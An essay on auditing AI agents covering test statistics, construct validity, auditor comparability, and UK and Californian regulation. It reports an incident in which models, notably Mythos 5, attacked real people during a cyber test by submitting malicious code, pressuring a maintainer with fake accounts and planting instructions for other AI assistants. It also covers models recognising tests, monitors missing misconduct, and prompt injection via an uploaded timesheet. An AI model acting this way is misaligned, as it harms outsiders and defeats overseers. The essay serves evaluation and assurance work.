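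An AI auditor with 3,000 clean trials has far stronger statistical evidence. But a busy agent may face a million requests a year, and nobody can check them all in advance. At that volume, a failure rate of 0.1% would mean 1,000 failures a year, each of which may be an actual leak.

### When the arithmetic fails

The 0.1% figure holds only if the trials are independent and resemble real use, attackers do not adapt, and the model does not change.

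It is easy to overstate how independent test runs are. In the narrower version of the web-page control, the tester ran the agent 1,000 times, ten times on each of 100 pages. If the agent nearly always reacts to a given page in the same way, the nine repeat runs on each page add almost nothing. The test then amounts to 100 trials, and the upper bound is 3% instead of 0.3%. An auditor who reports only the number of runs could therefore understate the upper bound by a factor of ten.

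The test pages must also resemble those the agent will visit in use. If the tester writes short pages in English but customers send the agent to long government sites in several languages, the bound applies to a kind of page the agent rarely visits.

An average failure rate is a reasonable guide to accidents but a poor one to attacks, because attackers can keep trying. If an agent fails 0.1% of the time, a single attack will almost certainly not work. But someone who makes 3,000 independent attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once, and will do better still if they learn from their failures. To measure resistance to attacks, an auditor could give skilled testers a fixed amount of time and report how many attempts they needed before one worked.

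### Whether a test measures what it names

A test has construct validity if it measures the quality it is named after. A "data protection" test that asks the payroll agent whether it may disclose a colleague's salary measures whether the agent can state the rule, not whether it follows the rule. In 2025, Bean and co-authors reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found weaknesses in how the designers defined what they were measuring, chose tasks and scored the answers. These weaknesses undermined the claims that people based on the scores.

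Testers may also examine only the model when they need to examine the full system. In *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, Davis, Martin and Moon (2026) cite a finding that 57.3% of measures for responsible AI target the model and only 3% target the full system. They screened 4,259 documents for audits that look at how the parts of an AI system work together, and kept 58. Nearly two-thirds of those proposed an approach instead of applying an existing one. Aerospace auditors, by contrast, must test the whole system for system-level faults. A tester who questions the payroll agent's underlying model on its own will learn little about what the agent does once it can send emails.

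An incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, shows how far a model's answers can differ from its conduct. In July 2026, AISI gave several models a cybersecurity challenge with open internet access and some safety filters turned off. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts such action in nine of the 43 runs by its model Mythos 5.

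In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that other people rely on. It submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created several fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into approving it. It also planted instructions meant to trick other AI coding assistants. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the maintainer refused the code. AISI found no resulting harm.

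In its written reasoning, Mythos 5 had called the people it was attacking "personas", as if they were simulated characters in the exercise. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this belief explained the attack. When the record of a model's work on a long task grows too long, the model writes a summary and continues from that. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. In each replay, they either let the model continue its task in a simulation with no internet connection or asked it directly about the maintainer and the rules.

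With about four additions, Mythos 5 began to answer more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and break the rules. But even with all 16 additions, it still attacked in every replay the researchers observed. An auditor who had only asked it questions would have passed it. When the researchers added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs, though with so few runs the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%.

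Mythos 5 was typical in this respect. Six of the seven models in the replays often attacked in situations where, when asked, they answered that an attack would harm real people. The size of this gap between answers and actions depended on the question. When the researchers asked simply whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in only three models. Two auditors using slightly different questionnaires could therefore have formed different impressions of the same model.

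Järviniemi and colleagues then built a broader test with 100 simulated scenarios in which a model has a permitted target but could attack an outsider instead. They measured how often each of eight models tried to deliver malicious code to the outsider and, when a model didn't try, what explanation appeared in its reasoning.

| Model | Developer | Runs with an attempted attack | Main reason for holding back |
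|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% | Harmful or out of scope |
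| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% | Practical barriers |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both had a perfect score of zero attacks, but for different reasons. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack was wrong, while GPT-5.5 mostly reasoned that it would be difficult, so GPT-5.5 might try an easier one. A buyer who saw only the scores might read both as evidence of restraint. Also, if each scenario counts as one trial, zero attacks in 100 scenarios rules out only attack rates above 3%.

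### Changes after the audit

The same table shows how quickly a result can go out of date. The rate rose from 0% to 7% to 32% across OpenAI's successive models. For Anthropic's models, it was 8% for Opus 4.8 and 60% for the more capable Mythos 5, then 1% or less for later models. An auditor who tested one version and assumed the next would behave similarly would have badly underestimated the rate in some cases and overestimated it in others.

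An AI model can behave differently after an update even when everyone followed the procedure. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. Controls for removing departing employees' access can also deteriorate, but usually because somebody stops following the procedure, and the records will show it.

The payroll supplier may have little say over when this happens, because it rents its model. Davis and colleagues mention Belo, an Argentine financial technology company that lost access to Anthropic's Claude without warning. The loss disrupted service for more than 60 accounts. A supplier in that position might switch models within hours to keep its product running, and its last audit would then describe a different agent.

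Safeguards can also lapse while the model stays the same. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed that month an eleven-month gap in one of its classifiers, the filters that screen for dangerous content, which it had not noticed earlier. Ordinary security auditing is well suited to catching such a failure because an auditor can sample dates across the year and check that the filter ran on each.

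### Models that recognise a test

Anthropic's recent models scored much better than Mythos 5 on AISI's scenarios, which could mean that Anthropic has fixed the problem or that the newer models are better at noticing tests. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test, which checks whether a model acts as intended, in only 2% of its runs. When the researchers asked afterwards what the exercise was for, it recognised this purpose 45% of the time. The newer Anthropic models were much more aware of being tested, so Järviniemi and colleagues could not say how much of the improvement came from better alignment. AISI and Anthropic disagree on the explanation, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

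Awareness of being tested can also make a model seem more dangerous than it is. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that its tool responses were fabricated, compared with 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and under 10% for the other models. If Astra attacked because it had concluded that no one could be hurt, its 32% attack rate may overstate how often it would attack a real person. AISI excluded Astra from the replays for this reason.

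It would still be a mistake to dismiss a failure because the model thought it was in a simulation. In July, Mythos 5 described its targets as simulated when they were real. The researchers compiled 15 kinds of plainly invalid argument that models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated. In one, a model inferred that the maintainer must be an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI assistant, although many human programmers keep such files. Every invalid argument they saw favoured continuing the attack. They call this "motivated reasoning" and recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model thought it was in a simulation.

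An auditor can follow that advice by giving full weight to failures and less weight to passes in which the model recognised the test. This makes certification harder, because a certificate depends on passes. Testers can make their simulations more realistic, as AISI is trying to do, but a more capable model may still recognise them as tests. Records of the system's behaviour in ordinary use avoid much of this problem, provided the auditor can get them.

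### What an auditor can get access to

Access matters even for understanding a single failure. Järviniemi and colleagues had the models' full written reasoning and the unredacted transcripts, and they say the reasoning was crucial to understanding the incident. Most customers of an AI company don't have this access and could not have repeated their work. A model's written reasoning is also imperfect evidence, because it comes from the system under examination and may not reflect what drove its behaviour. In a separate incident at Anthropic, the software that scans transcripts for misconduct would probably not have flagged Mythos 5, because the model's mistaken reasoning made its actions look justified.

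Logs, like the list of leavers, are useful only if they are complete. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how hard it is for a frontier developer to be sure its logs are complete. In July the company searched about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which its models might have reached the internet, and it disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into other organisations' systems. In August, while gathering transcripts for the evaluation group METR, its staff found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. Software flagged 9.2 million of them for Claude to review, and this turned up no further cases as serious.

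Anthropic had every reason to find the fourth incident in its first search, but it missed it and did not know where to look. The incident came to light because an outsider was about to see the records. This is a modest argument for auditing even honest companies. An auditor who samples from a company's list of transcripts should also first ask how the company made the list. AISI had to do a similar search after its own incident, and iTnews reports that AISI reviewed about 40,000 old transcripts.

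Auditors also need to interview people, since records and behavioural tests seldom explain why somebody made a decision. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) describes an assurance process built around interviews with everyone involved in a system, from the leaders who approved it to the people it affects. The assessor combines the interviews with data, models and test results, and rates the system against a table of good practice. The researchers tried the process on a tool that tags business documents and on one that a public agency uses to allocate housing help, and asked six experts for their views. They found that it picked up problems particular to each system, though two pilots run by its designers are thin evidence that it works.

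### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

METR's work with Anthropic in 2026 is the best record so far of how access affects an auditor's conclusions. In its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, Anthropic argues that catastrophic harm from its models was unlikely. On misalignment, where a model pursues aims that its developer did not intend, Anthropic argues that its models probably cannot do much harm undetected, that they are unlikely to be severely misaligned, and that its safeguards would probably stop most of the harm if they were. It had raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" since February.

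*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gave METR's assessment in October. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, did not inspect the company's systems, and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication. It redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions while the company checked the text.

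Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and gave much less credit to the safeguards or the alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

It makes sense that the assessment relied mostly on evidence about capability. A model too weak to carry out a catastrophic plan unnoticed is not very dangerous, whatever its aims, so the auditor does not have to establish them. Evidence about aims comes largely from tests that a model may recognise. But a conclusion that depends on a model's weakness will not last. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reported that Anthropic already had a more capable model than Mythos 5 in heavy internal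 use by August. Anthropic also lists as limitations that its models may be better at acting covertly than it believes and that their abilities may jump suddenly. As models improve, auditors will have to rely more on evidence about alignment and safeguards, and METR found that evidence weak.

The internal version of the report contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one. These examples made Jurkovic and colleagues think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, although they did not overturn the reviewers' overall judgement. A careful outsider with only the public report would have trusted the monitoring too much and had no way to find out.

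Access improved in October, when Anthropic gave METR researchers employee-level access to its internal systems, according to *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026). In November METR published two assessments based on extensive confidential data about how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. One, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but added that those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

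In the other assessment, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. The auditor was better informed, but readers had less chance to check its reasoning. SOC 2 reports have a milder version of this problem, because suppliers restrict who may read them, but a customer who receives one can see every test and its result.

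Some people doubt that more access would give auditors anything firm enough to verify yet. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, the researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026) argues that talk of auditing is premature because companies do not make standardised claims about the risk of losing control of AI, nobody has settled methods for measuring it, and good benchmark scores may only mean that a model learned to game the benchmark during training. She wants the evidence to be public so that researchers can develop standards from it. METR's experience supports her argument for the largest claims, on which the reviewers could offer a best guess but not the positive opinion that an accountant gives at reasonable assurance. The payroll supplier's claims are much smaller, and an auditor could verify many of them now with the right records.

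### A minimum evidence file

The records below would let a second auditor see what the first one relied on. Security auditors already collect some of them, but nearly every record would have different contents for an AI system.

| Item | What it should contain | Routine or new? |
|---|---|---|
| Version identifiers | The exact model, prompts, tools, permissions and filters under test, with dates | Routine for the supplier's software; new for models and prompts |
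| Test sets | The cases, who chose them, how many are truly different, and which ones the supplier had seen | New, though penetration testers keep similar notes |
| Test results | Runs and failures, attempts needed for a successful attack, and signs that the model recognised the test | New |
| Logs | Access and approval records, plus the agent's actions and, where available, its reasoning | Routine for access and approvals; new for the rest |
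| Incident records | Failures in use and in testing, with a definition of what counts as one | Routine for use; new for misconduct during tests |
| Change history | Every change to the system, including the developer's updates, and the date of the next test | Routine for the supplier's own changes; new for the developer's updates and the retests |
| Record of access | What the auditor asked for, what somebody withheld, and whether it mattered to the conclusion | Routine in outline; new in this detail |

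An auditor would need incidents to be carefully defined, because one supplier's count of runs can't be compared directly with another's count of instances. AISI's public report counts 10 runs with unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. The institute's technical paper, which Willison quotes on his weblog, counts 19 instances of unsanctioned action on the live internet, including some that targeted real people.

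METR has already provided a template for the record of access. Its November assessment of Anthropic's research includes a table of the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss, so readers can at least tell where they are taking METR's word.

The payroll supplier could put together most of this file itself, though it would have to keep much fuller logs than it needs for a SOC 2 examination. It would depend on the developer for notice of model updates and for access to the model's reasoning, so its contract would have to provide for both. The auditor could then sign a conclusion such as: "Between 1 and 30 September, version 4.2 of the agent sent out no planted customer record in trials on 3,000 different web pages, none of which the supplier had seen." The auditor could add that this rules out failure rates above 0.1% on pages of that kind, and that the conclusion lapses when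 the supplier changes the model, but could not sign a statement that the agent is safe from prompt injection.

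## Whether two auditors would reach comparable conclusions

A buyer comparing two AI payroll agents may receive a clean report on each from different auditors. The comparison is useful only if either auditor would have reached much the same conclusion about either agent. To do so, the auditors would need similar competence and the same scope, criteria, level of assurance and reporting format. AI auditors have agreed on little of this so far.

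### Two clean reports on one agent

Suppose the payroll supplier hires two auditors to examine version 4.2 of its agent in the same month. Both are honest and careful, but they plan their work separately.

| | First auditor | Second auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The approval step for emails the agent sends | The agent's answers to employees' questions |
| Criteria | The supplier's commitments to its customers | At most ten disclosures of a colleague's pay in 10,000 replies |
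| Level of assurance | Reasonable | Limited |
| Form of report | An opinion with a list of tests and results | A two-page letter with a score |
| Competence | Accountants who know SOC 2 | Machine learning specialists |

The first auditor samples 25 emails and finds that an employee approved each one. The second reads the results of the supplier's own test, in which the agent disclosed a salary in four of 10,000 replies, then asks staff how they ran the test and repeats 200 of the requests. Both issue clean reports. A month later, an employee uploads a timesheet containing a hidden instruction, and the agent changes the bank account that receives a colleague's wages.

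Neither report was wrong, because neither auditor had looked at what the agent could do with an uploaded file. To prevent this, a shared scope would have to list every way material can reach the agent and every action the agent can take. A buyer could then see which combinations each auditor had left out.

The auditors also apply different criteria. If the supplier never promised its customers a limit on salary disclosures, it could keep all its commitments to them and still disclose more salaries than the second auditor's limit allows. The second auditor, who offers only limited assurance, may report only that it found no indication that the supplier's figures were materially wrong. A hurried buyer could easily read that as equal to the first auditor's positive opinion. Brundage and colleagues' AI Assurance Levels would make this difference easier to notice in audits of frontier developers,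 but two audits at the same level could still use different tests.

A careful buyer can notice that nobody tried uploading a file if the report lists the tests, but not if it is a letter with a score. An auditor's competence is harder to judge from outside. An accountant may accept a weak set of attacks because they look technical, and a machine learning specialist may accept an incomplete log because they do not think to ask what is missing.

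Even auditors who agreed on all of this could reach opposite conclusions by chance. Suppose each runs the agent once on the same 100 hostile web pages and fails it if it leaks a single record. If the agent leaks at random in 1% of such encounters, it passes with probability 0.99^100, or 36.6%. The probability that one auditor passes it and the other fails it is therefore:

2 × 0.366 × 0.634 = 0.464

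So the auditors would disagree about the same agent nearly half the time. They would agree much more often if each test had 1,000 encounters and a limit of 20 leaks. The agent would then leak about ten times in each test and very rarely exceed 20, so both auditors would almost always pass it. They would still disagree about an agent whose true rate was close to 2%. Security auditors have a milder version of this problem when they draw different samples of leavers, but either auditor can settle a doubt by checking the whole list.

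### How far apart AI audits are

Davis and colleagues reviewed audits that examine how the parts of an AI system work together, and their review gives some idea of how much auditors would have to agree on. In November 2024 they searched six databases for "audit" or a related word within three words of a term such as "algorithmic" or "machine learning". Reviewers then voted on each document. To qualify, an audit had to examine more than the model, such as whether a hospital's software passes patient records to a diagnostic model in the right format, or how doctors use the model's recommendations.

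The 58 documents that qualified contained more than 28 approaches, including frameworks, scorecards, catalogues, simulations and plug-ins. Together, these were meant to assess 33 qualities. The average document covered seven, and one listed 18. Technical performance was the most common quality, appearing in 69% of documents, followed by transparency (57%), and accountability and robustness (48% each).

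Even when documents used the same term, they did not always mean the same thing by it. One treated "trust" as a heading for six other qualities, including fairness, reliability and security. Another claimed to audit systems that classify melanomas, but according to Davis and colleagues it measured only the performance of the models inside them. A buyer who compared that audit with one of a whole clinic's use of such a tool would be comparing assessments of different things under the same name.

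The documents produced nine kinds of result, and most produced more than one. About half produced numerical measures, a third produced a category such as pass or fail, 19% produced a summary or report, and only 3% produced a standard or certificate. Fewer than one in twenty referred to an established standard or certification, where auditors would normally find common criteria.

The documents often did not make clear who the auditor was. Fewer than half used the word "auditor", and in two-thirds several roles shared the work. Nearly three-quarters used an internal approach, partly because outsiders could not get access to the data or the model. In aerospace, by contrast, outside auditors must complete training in the industry's quality standard.

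Access also shaped what people audited. The auditors of Pymetrics, a hiring platform, for example, limited their work to a single product because they could not get access to the other tools around it. Two auditors who started with the same plan for the same company could therefore audit different things if their access differed. The reviewers contrast this with an international audit programme for medical devices that gives regulators full access to the systems under audit.

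The review probably makes AI auditing look more fragmented than it is in the market. Researchers get published for proposing something new, and a search for academic papers on security auditing might also find dozens of approaches. Davis and colleagues excluded ISO and IEEE standards, although those are the documents most likely to contain common criteria. Their searches also ended almost two years before the AICPA and AIUC announced their joint offering. The review is good evidence that researchers have not converged on a method, but weaker evidence about audit firms, whose customers ask for familiar documents.

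### A trial of a common report

Kim and colleagues have tried to design the kind of common report that the review found missing. Their maturity matrix, a table of good practice, covers an AI system from the first decision to build it to monitoring in use. Each row describes one property of the system and what an assessor should see at each of four levels: lagging, basic, intermediate and industry-leading. The assessor grades the team's process and its outcome separately.

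One row covers organisational feasibility, or whether the system fits the way the organisation works. A team that never considered how staff do the task today is lagging on process. If the finished system is worse than the existing arrangement in every relevant respect, it is lagging on outcome. The payroll supplier could score well on process by interviewing its customers' staff, and badly on outcome by ignoring what they said.

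The assessor then gives the whole system one of four ratings. The lowest means the assessor did not have enough access to judge. The other three mean that access was adequate and the system fell short of baseline expectations, met the baseline without evidence of best practice, or met best practice. The separate rating for inadequate access lets readers tell a poor system from one the assessor could not examine properly.

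The wording of the levels leaves much to the assessor's judgement. For the outcome of organisational feasibility, a system is basic if it aligns with "some" existing best practices and intermediate if it aligns with "most". Two assessors could easily assign different levels based on the same evidence, so criteria worded like this may not be reliable enough for an attestation.

The early test did not examine whether two auditors would reach comparable conclusions. The researchers interviewed four people who had worked on the document-tagging tool and used what they learned to design the matrix. They then applied the matrix to that tool, revised their interview questions and moved on to the housing tool, where they interviewed seven people. They did not collect the systems' data, performance records or documentation, so the pilots mainly tested the process half of the method. The project's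 funders included PwC, which sells AI assurance.

The pilots produced specific findings. The team behind the tagging tool had not consulted its intended users properly at the start, and a designer told the researchers that the team had ended up "building something that no one was asking for". An auditor who checked only whether the model tagged documents accurately would have missed this. But other interviewers might have found different problems, and no second team assessed either tool.

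The six experts were broadly positive, particularly about assessing both process and outcomes. Three thought assessors could make mistakes because of their skills, inconsistent judgements or failure to work out in advance what information they needed. One repeatedly called the method too high-level, and another thought it suited general-purpose AI less well. Kim and colleagues concluded that assessors need to adapt the questions to each organisation. That is sensible for finding problems, but each adaptation makes the reports harder to compare.

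A better test of comparability would be for two teams to assess the same system without consulting each other. Suppose each team grades 40 items as pass or fail, each passes 36, and they agree on 36. Agreement of 90% sounds high, but teams that passed nine items in ten at random would agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement between raters, corrects for this:

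(0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44

The teams achieved less than half of the agreement possible beyond chance. Correcting for chance matters in certification because most applicants pass, so auditors could agree often without being good at identifying weak applicants.

### What a common test adds

A buyer can also compare models without relying on separate auditors if one tester runs the same test on all of them. For example, Järviniemi and colleagues gave eight models the same 100 simulated chances to attack an outsider. Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack in 60% of runs, and Opus 5.5, also from Anthropic, tried in none.

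A management certificate could not show that difference, because a single ISO/IEC 42001 certificate could cover a company's management of both models. A SOC 2 report on a supplier using one of the models would not normally include such a figure either.

Small differences in the scores deserve less weight because a single scenario could produce them. If all 100 scenarios had the same number of runs, a model that always attacked in one and never in the others would score 1%, which is what a third Anthropic model, Opus 5, scored. Mythos 5's 60% would require attempts in at least 60 scenarios.

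A good score on such a test would not replace an audit of the payroll agent, because the supplier adds its own prompts, tools and filters to the model, and the agent's work differs from the test tasks. Crick (2026), in *Have your say on AI testing and assurance in the UK*, makes the general point that a prospective user needs to know the conditions of a test, the uncertainty in its results and how far they apply in the user's own setting. An auditor could supply some of that information by running a shared set of payroll scenarios on each supplier's finished product and publishing the scores beside the audit opinion. Suppliers would then have a reason to prepare for those scenarios in particular, as with any published test.

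### A standard form can hide poor work

SOC 2 has shared criteria and required report contents, but its history suggests that these are not enough to make auditors' conclusions comparable. Terry O'Brien of Schellman described reports that were identical apart from the client's logo, and any two of them would look perfectly comparable to a buyer. A standard form helps honest auditors present their work clearly, but careless auditors can also use it to produce reports that look complete.

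Sound audits can produce similar reports. Two small companies that use the same compliance software may well have the same controls, and an efficient auditor may test them in the same way. Peer reviewers therefore have to examine the work behind the reports. Comparing several of a firm's engagements can expose copied work, but it is less likely to catch a firm that varies the wording and does very little testing.

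Repeating some of the tests is a more direct check. For the leaver control, a reviewer can take the same 25 names a year later and compare the same dates. An AI test is harder to repeat because the reviewer needs the same model, prompts, tools and test cases, and the developer may have withdrawn the model by then. The reviewer could still use saved transcripts to check whether the auditor counted the failures correctly, but not whether a fresh run would have given the same count. Peer review of AI audits would therefore depend heavily on how much of the test record the auditor kept.

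### Independence and accreditation

Peer review applies to licensed accountants, and many people who test AI are not accountants. Avani Desai is chief executive of Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) criticises a September 2026 accord between the White House and AI companies because it calls for independent assessments without defining who may carry them out or what independence requires. She argues that two developers could keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour.

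Desai gives the example of an evaluator who agrees to a narrow scope and issues a favourable report, which customers may mistake for a general endorsement. Customers should be even more sceptical if the evaluator helped design the controls. Desai wants minimum qualifications, published methods, disclosure of conflicts of interest and independent review of assessors' work. Schellman would benefit from such rules because it already has accreditation that newer competitors may lack. But auditors who check their own designs have a conflict of interest regardless of Schellman's incentives, and Desai also warns against making assurance too expensive for small developers.

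Accreditation is the established check on bodies that certify management systems. These bodies follow a general standard, ISO/IEC 17021-1. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, adds requirements for those that certify organisations under ISO/IEC 42001, including what their auditors must know about AI. In September 2025, the UK government described the accreditation of this work by UKAS, the national accreditor, as a pilot, and UKAS was still developing it after that.

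Once accreditors apply the same requirements, buyers will have better reason to treat ISO/IEC 42001 certificates from different bodies as equivalent. That equivalence will cover how well each body audits an organisation's management of AI, so two accredited bodies could both certify the payroll supplier without testing whether its agent leaks salaries.

AIUC-1 includes tests of behaviour, but AIUC has several roles that security assurance usually divides among separate organisations. In the ISO system, one organisation publishes the standard, certification bodies decide who meets it, and accreditors check the certification bodies. According to Sigman and Zeltser, AIUC writes its own standard, helps clients fix gaps, runs the technical tests and issues the certificate. It also sells insurance for AI agents.

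These roles create conflicting incentives. A company that earns money from certificates has a reason to keep its tests easy enough to pass, and one that has advised a client may be reluctant to fail it. Insurance could push the other way, because an insurer that bears some of the losses loses money when a test is too lenient. But an insurer mainly cares about losses its policies cover. If a policy excludes claims over poor tax advice, the insurer might lose nothing when an agent gives employees such advice.

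The accredited auditors who collect evidence and write the reports provide a partial check. Having one company run the tests may also make the results more consistent than having many firms run them. But outsiders cannot tell whether a second tester would agree until another tester applies the same requirements to the same agents. Desai calls the joint offering promising, and adds that strong methods cannot guarantee credible results unless the assessors are independent and competent.

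### The British plan

The UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) considered how to improve the quality of AI auditors. It estimated that the UK's AI assurance market had more than 524 companies and was worth about £1 billion in 2024, but said the quality of what they sold was unclear. Individuals could get certificates of competence, but UKAS had not accredited any of the organisations that issued them.

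The department considered supporting certification or registration of individual auditors, certification of the processes they use, or accreditation of their firms. It left certification of AI products out of the plan.

Process certification would improve comparability the most, because two firms certified for the same bias test should run it in the same way. BSI already bases its algorithm testing service on technical standards, including one on measuring bias. But the department noted that many assurance firms tailor their work to the client and that good practice is still changing. It warned that certification "may risk inferring consensus where it does not exist". Certification could also be slow. Certifying a product's security under Common Criteria, an international scheme, takes six months to a year on average, and many firms have avoided it because of the cost.

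DSIT thought accrediting firms would have limited effect while there were so few standards to accredit them against. It therefore started with individual auditors, although it considered it too early for a regulator of the profession. Its research with the Alan Turing Institute found that firms mostly trained AI auditors themselves and that there was no clear route into the work. Better training should reduce mistakes such as accepting a weak set of attacks, but it will not by itself lead two auditors to choose the same tests.

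The government's website now labels the roadmap as first published under the Starmer government of 2024 to 2026, but does not mark it as withdrawn. Work on it continued well into 2026, and in June *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026), from the trade association techUK, reported that a consortium had started work. The department convened the consortium, and BCS, the professional body for IT, leads it, as BCS's *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly* explains. techUK's follow-up, *One year on*, lists a voluntary code of ethics, a skills framework and a map of the information that developers need to give auditors.

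The plan has since moved a little closer to common tests. The National Physical Laboratory, which maintains the country's measurement standards, has opened a Centre for AI Measurement under the government's assurance fund. According to Crick, it asked in September for evidence on testing problems to help decide which to address first. The government still appears to be following the roadmap, though much of what was promised is unfinished and the code of ethics will be voluntary.

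### The Californian laws

On September 9, 2026, California's governor signed SB 813, on independent verification organisations (IVOs), and its companion AB 1405, on a register of AI auditors. The enacted text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2028 to develop criteria for designating IVOs and procedures for suspending them.

The law partly provides the definition of independence that Desai wants. The agency must consider whether an applicant has enough technical expertise, manages its conflicts of interest and is free from the control of the company it assesses. An IVO may accept payment from that company at market rates, but neither the payment nor its amount may depend on the result. The agency can withdraw a designation for misleading statements, poor records or conduct that casts doubt on the IVO's competence.

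SB 813 does much less to make conclusions comparable. Each applicant proposes the "benchmarks, technologies, metrics, and methodologies" it will use. One IVO could test the payroll agent with hostile web pages and another with questions from employees, and the state could designate both. The agency must align its criteria with existing audit standards where practicable and convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The groups might produce common tests, but the law does not require them to.

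Under an earlier version of the bill, a state commission would have written two sets of standards for AI auditors, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. One set would have covered compliance with California law, and the other would have identified systems that substantially exceeded the minimum. A buyer could then have asked which standard a product had met. The enacted law has neither the commission nor the standards, so auditors have more freedom to develop methods, but buyers have less to compare.

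Legislators also dropped a provision that worried sceptics of audits. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that an early draft would have presumed that a developer had taken reasonable care if an approved body had certified its model or application, leaving an injured person to prove otherwise. Under the final law, an audit performed under a standard identified by the agency is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit, so a court can consider how thorough the audit was. Hiring an IVO is voluntary, and the law states that it does not amount to a state endorsement of any AI system.

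AB 1405 regulates a wider group of auditors. According to the legislative digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the agency must set up a public register by January 1, 2029. From then on, only registered auditors may sell or conduct the audits the law covers. They must give the client a report with a signed statement that they followed the law. Members of the public can report misconduct, and violations can lead to removal from the register and referral to the state's attorney general.

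Registered auditors may not seek or accept a job with a client while working on its audit, or audit a company in which they have an interest likely to impair their independence. An earlier version of these rules would also have barred them from joining a client for 12 months after the audit. Licensed accountants are exempt from some of the reporting and independence rules if they meet certain conditions, and California's accountancy board investigates complaints against them. So even within one state, two AI auditors doing the same work may answer to different bodies.

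The laws may have little effect on voluntary certificates. SB 813 defines a covered audit as one that assesses controls, processes or systems necessary for compliance with state law. If the agency reads AB 1405 the same way, a voluntary AIUC-1 audit of the payroll agent could fall outside the register, even though buyers are most likely to see that kind of report.

Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex (2026) that the laws are a sign of more requirements to come and that 2027 will be "the year of the AI audit". California's criteria for IVOs may not arrive until the end of that year, and its auditors will not have to register until a year later.

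## Whether law, buyers and insurers will demand AI attestations

California will have a public register of AI auditors by 2029, but those auditors will have clients only if someone is willing to turn down suppliers that lack an audit report. Government departments, card networks and worried customers eventually turned down suppliers that lacked security reports, though often years after the first usable standard. AI has had an international management-system standard since December 2023. The history of security assurance gives a rough idea of how long routine demand for AI reports might take to develop, and who might create it.

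### How security assurance became routine

The US Department of Defense published the first widely used computer security criteria in 1983, known as the Orange Book after the colour of the cover. They graded systems from D, the lowest, up to A1. In 1987 a federal policy gave agencies five years to bring systems with sensitive information up to C2, a modest grade that required individual log-ins and a record of each user's actions. Manufacturers that wanted to sell to the government therefore sought the grade. But evaluation was slow and narrow. Microsoft's Windows NT 3.5 earned its C2 rating in 1995, after its successor had gone on sale, and the rating covered only a computer with no network connection.

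In 1996 the United States, Canada and several European countries published the Common Criteria to replace their separate schemes, and ISO adopted them in 1999. The demand again came from governments. From July 2002, American agencies buying security technology for national security systems generally had to choose evaluated products.

BSI published BS 7799 in 1995 as a code of good practice. Organisations could not get certified until BSI added a second part in 1998, which ISO/IEC 27001 replaced in 2005. The ISO Survey, an annual count of certificates, found about 5,800 at the end of 2006, more than half of them in Japan, then about 27,500 at the end of 2015 and 71,500 at the end of 2022. Large customers put the certificate in their tenders one by one, and suppliers that had it used it to compete against rivals that did not, so no single law or buyer caused this growth.

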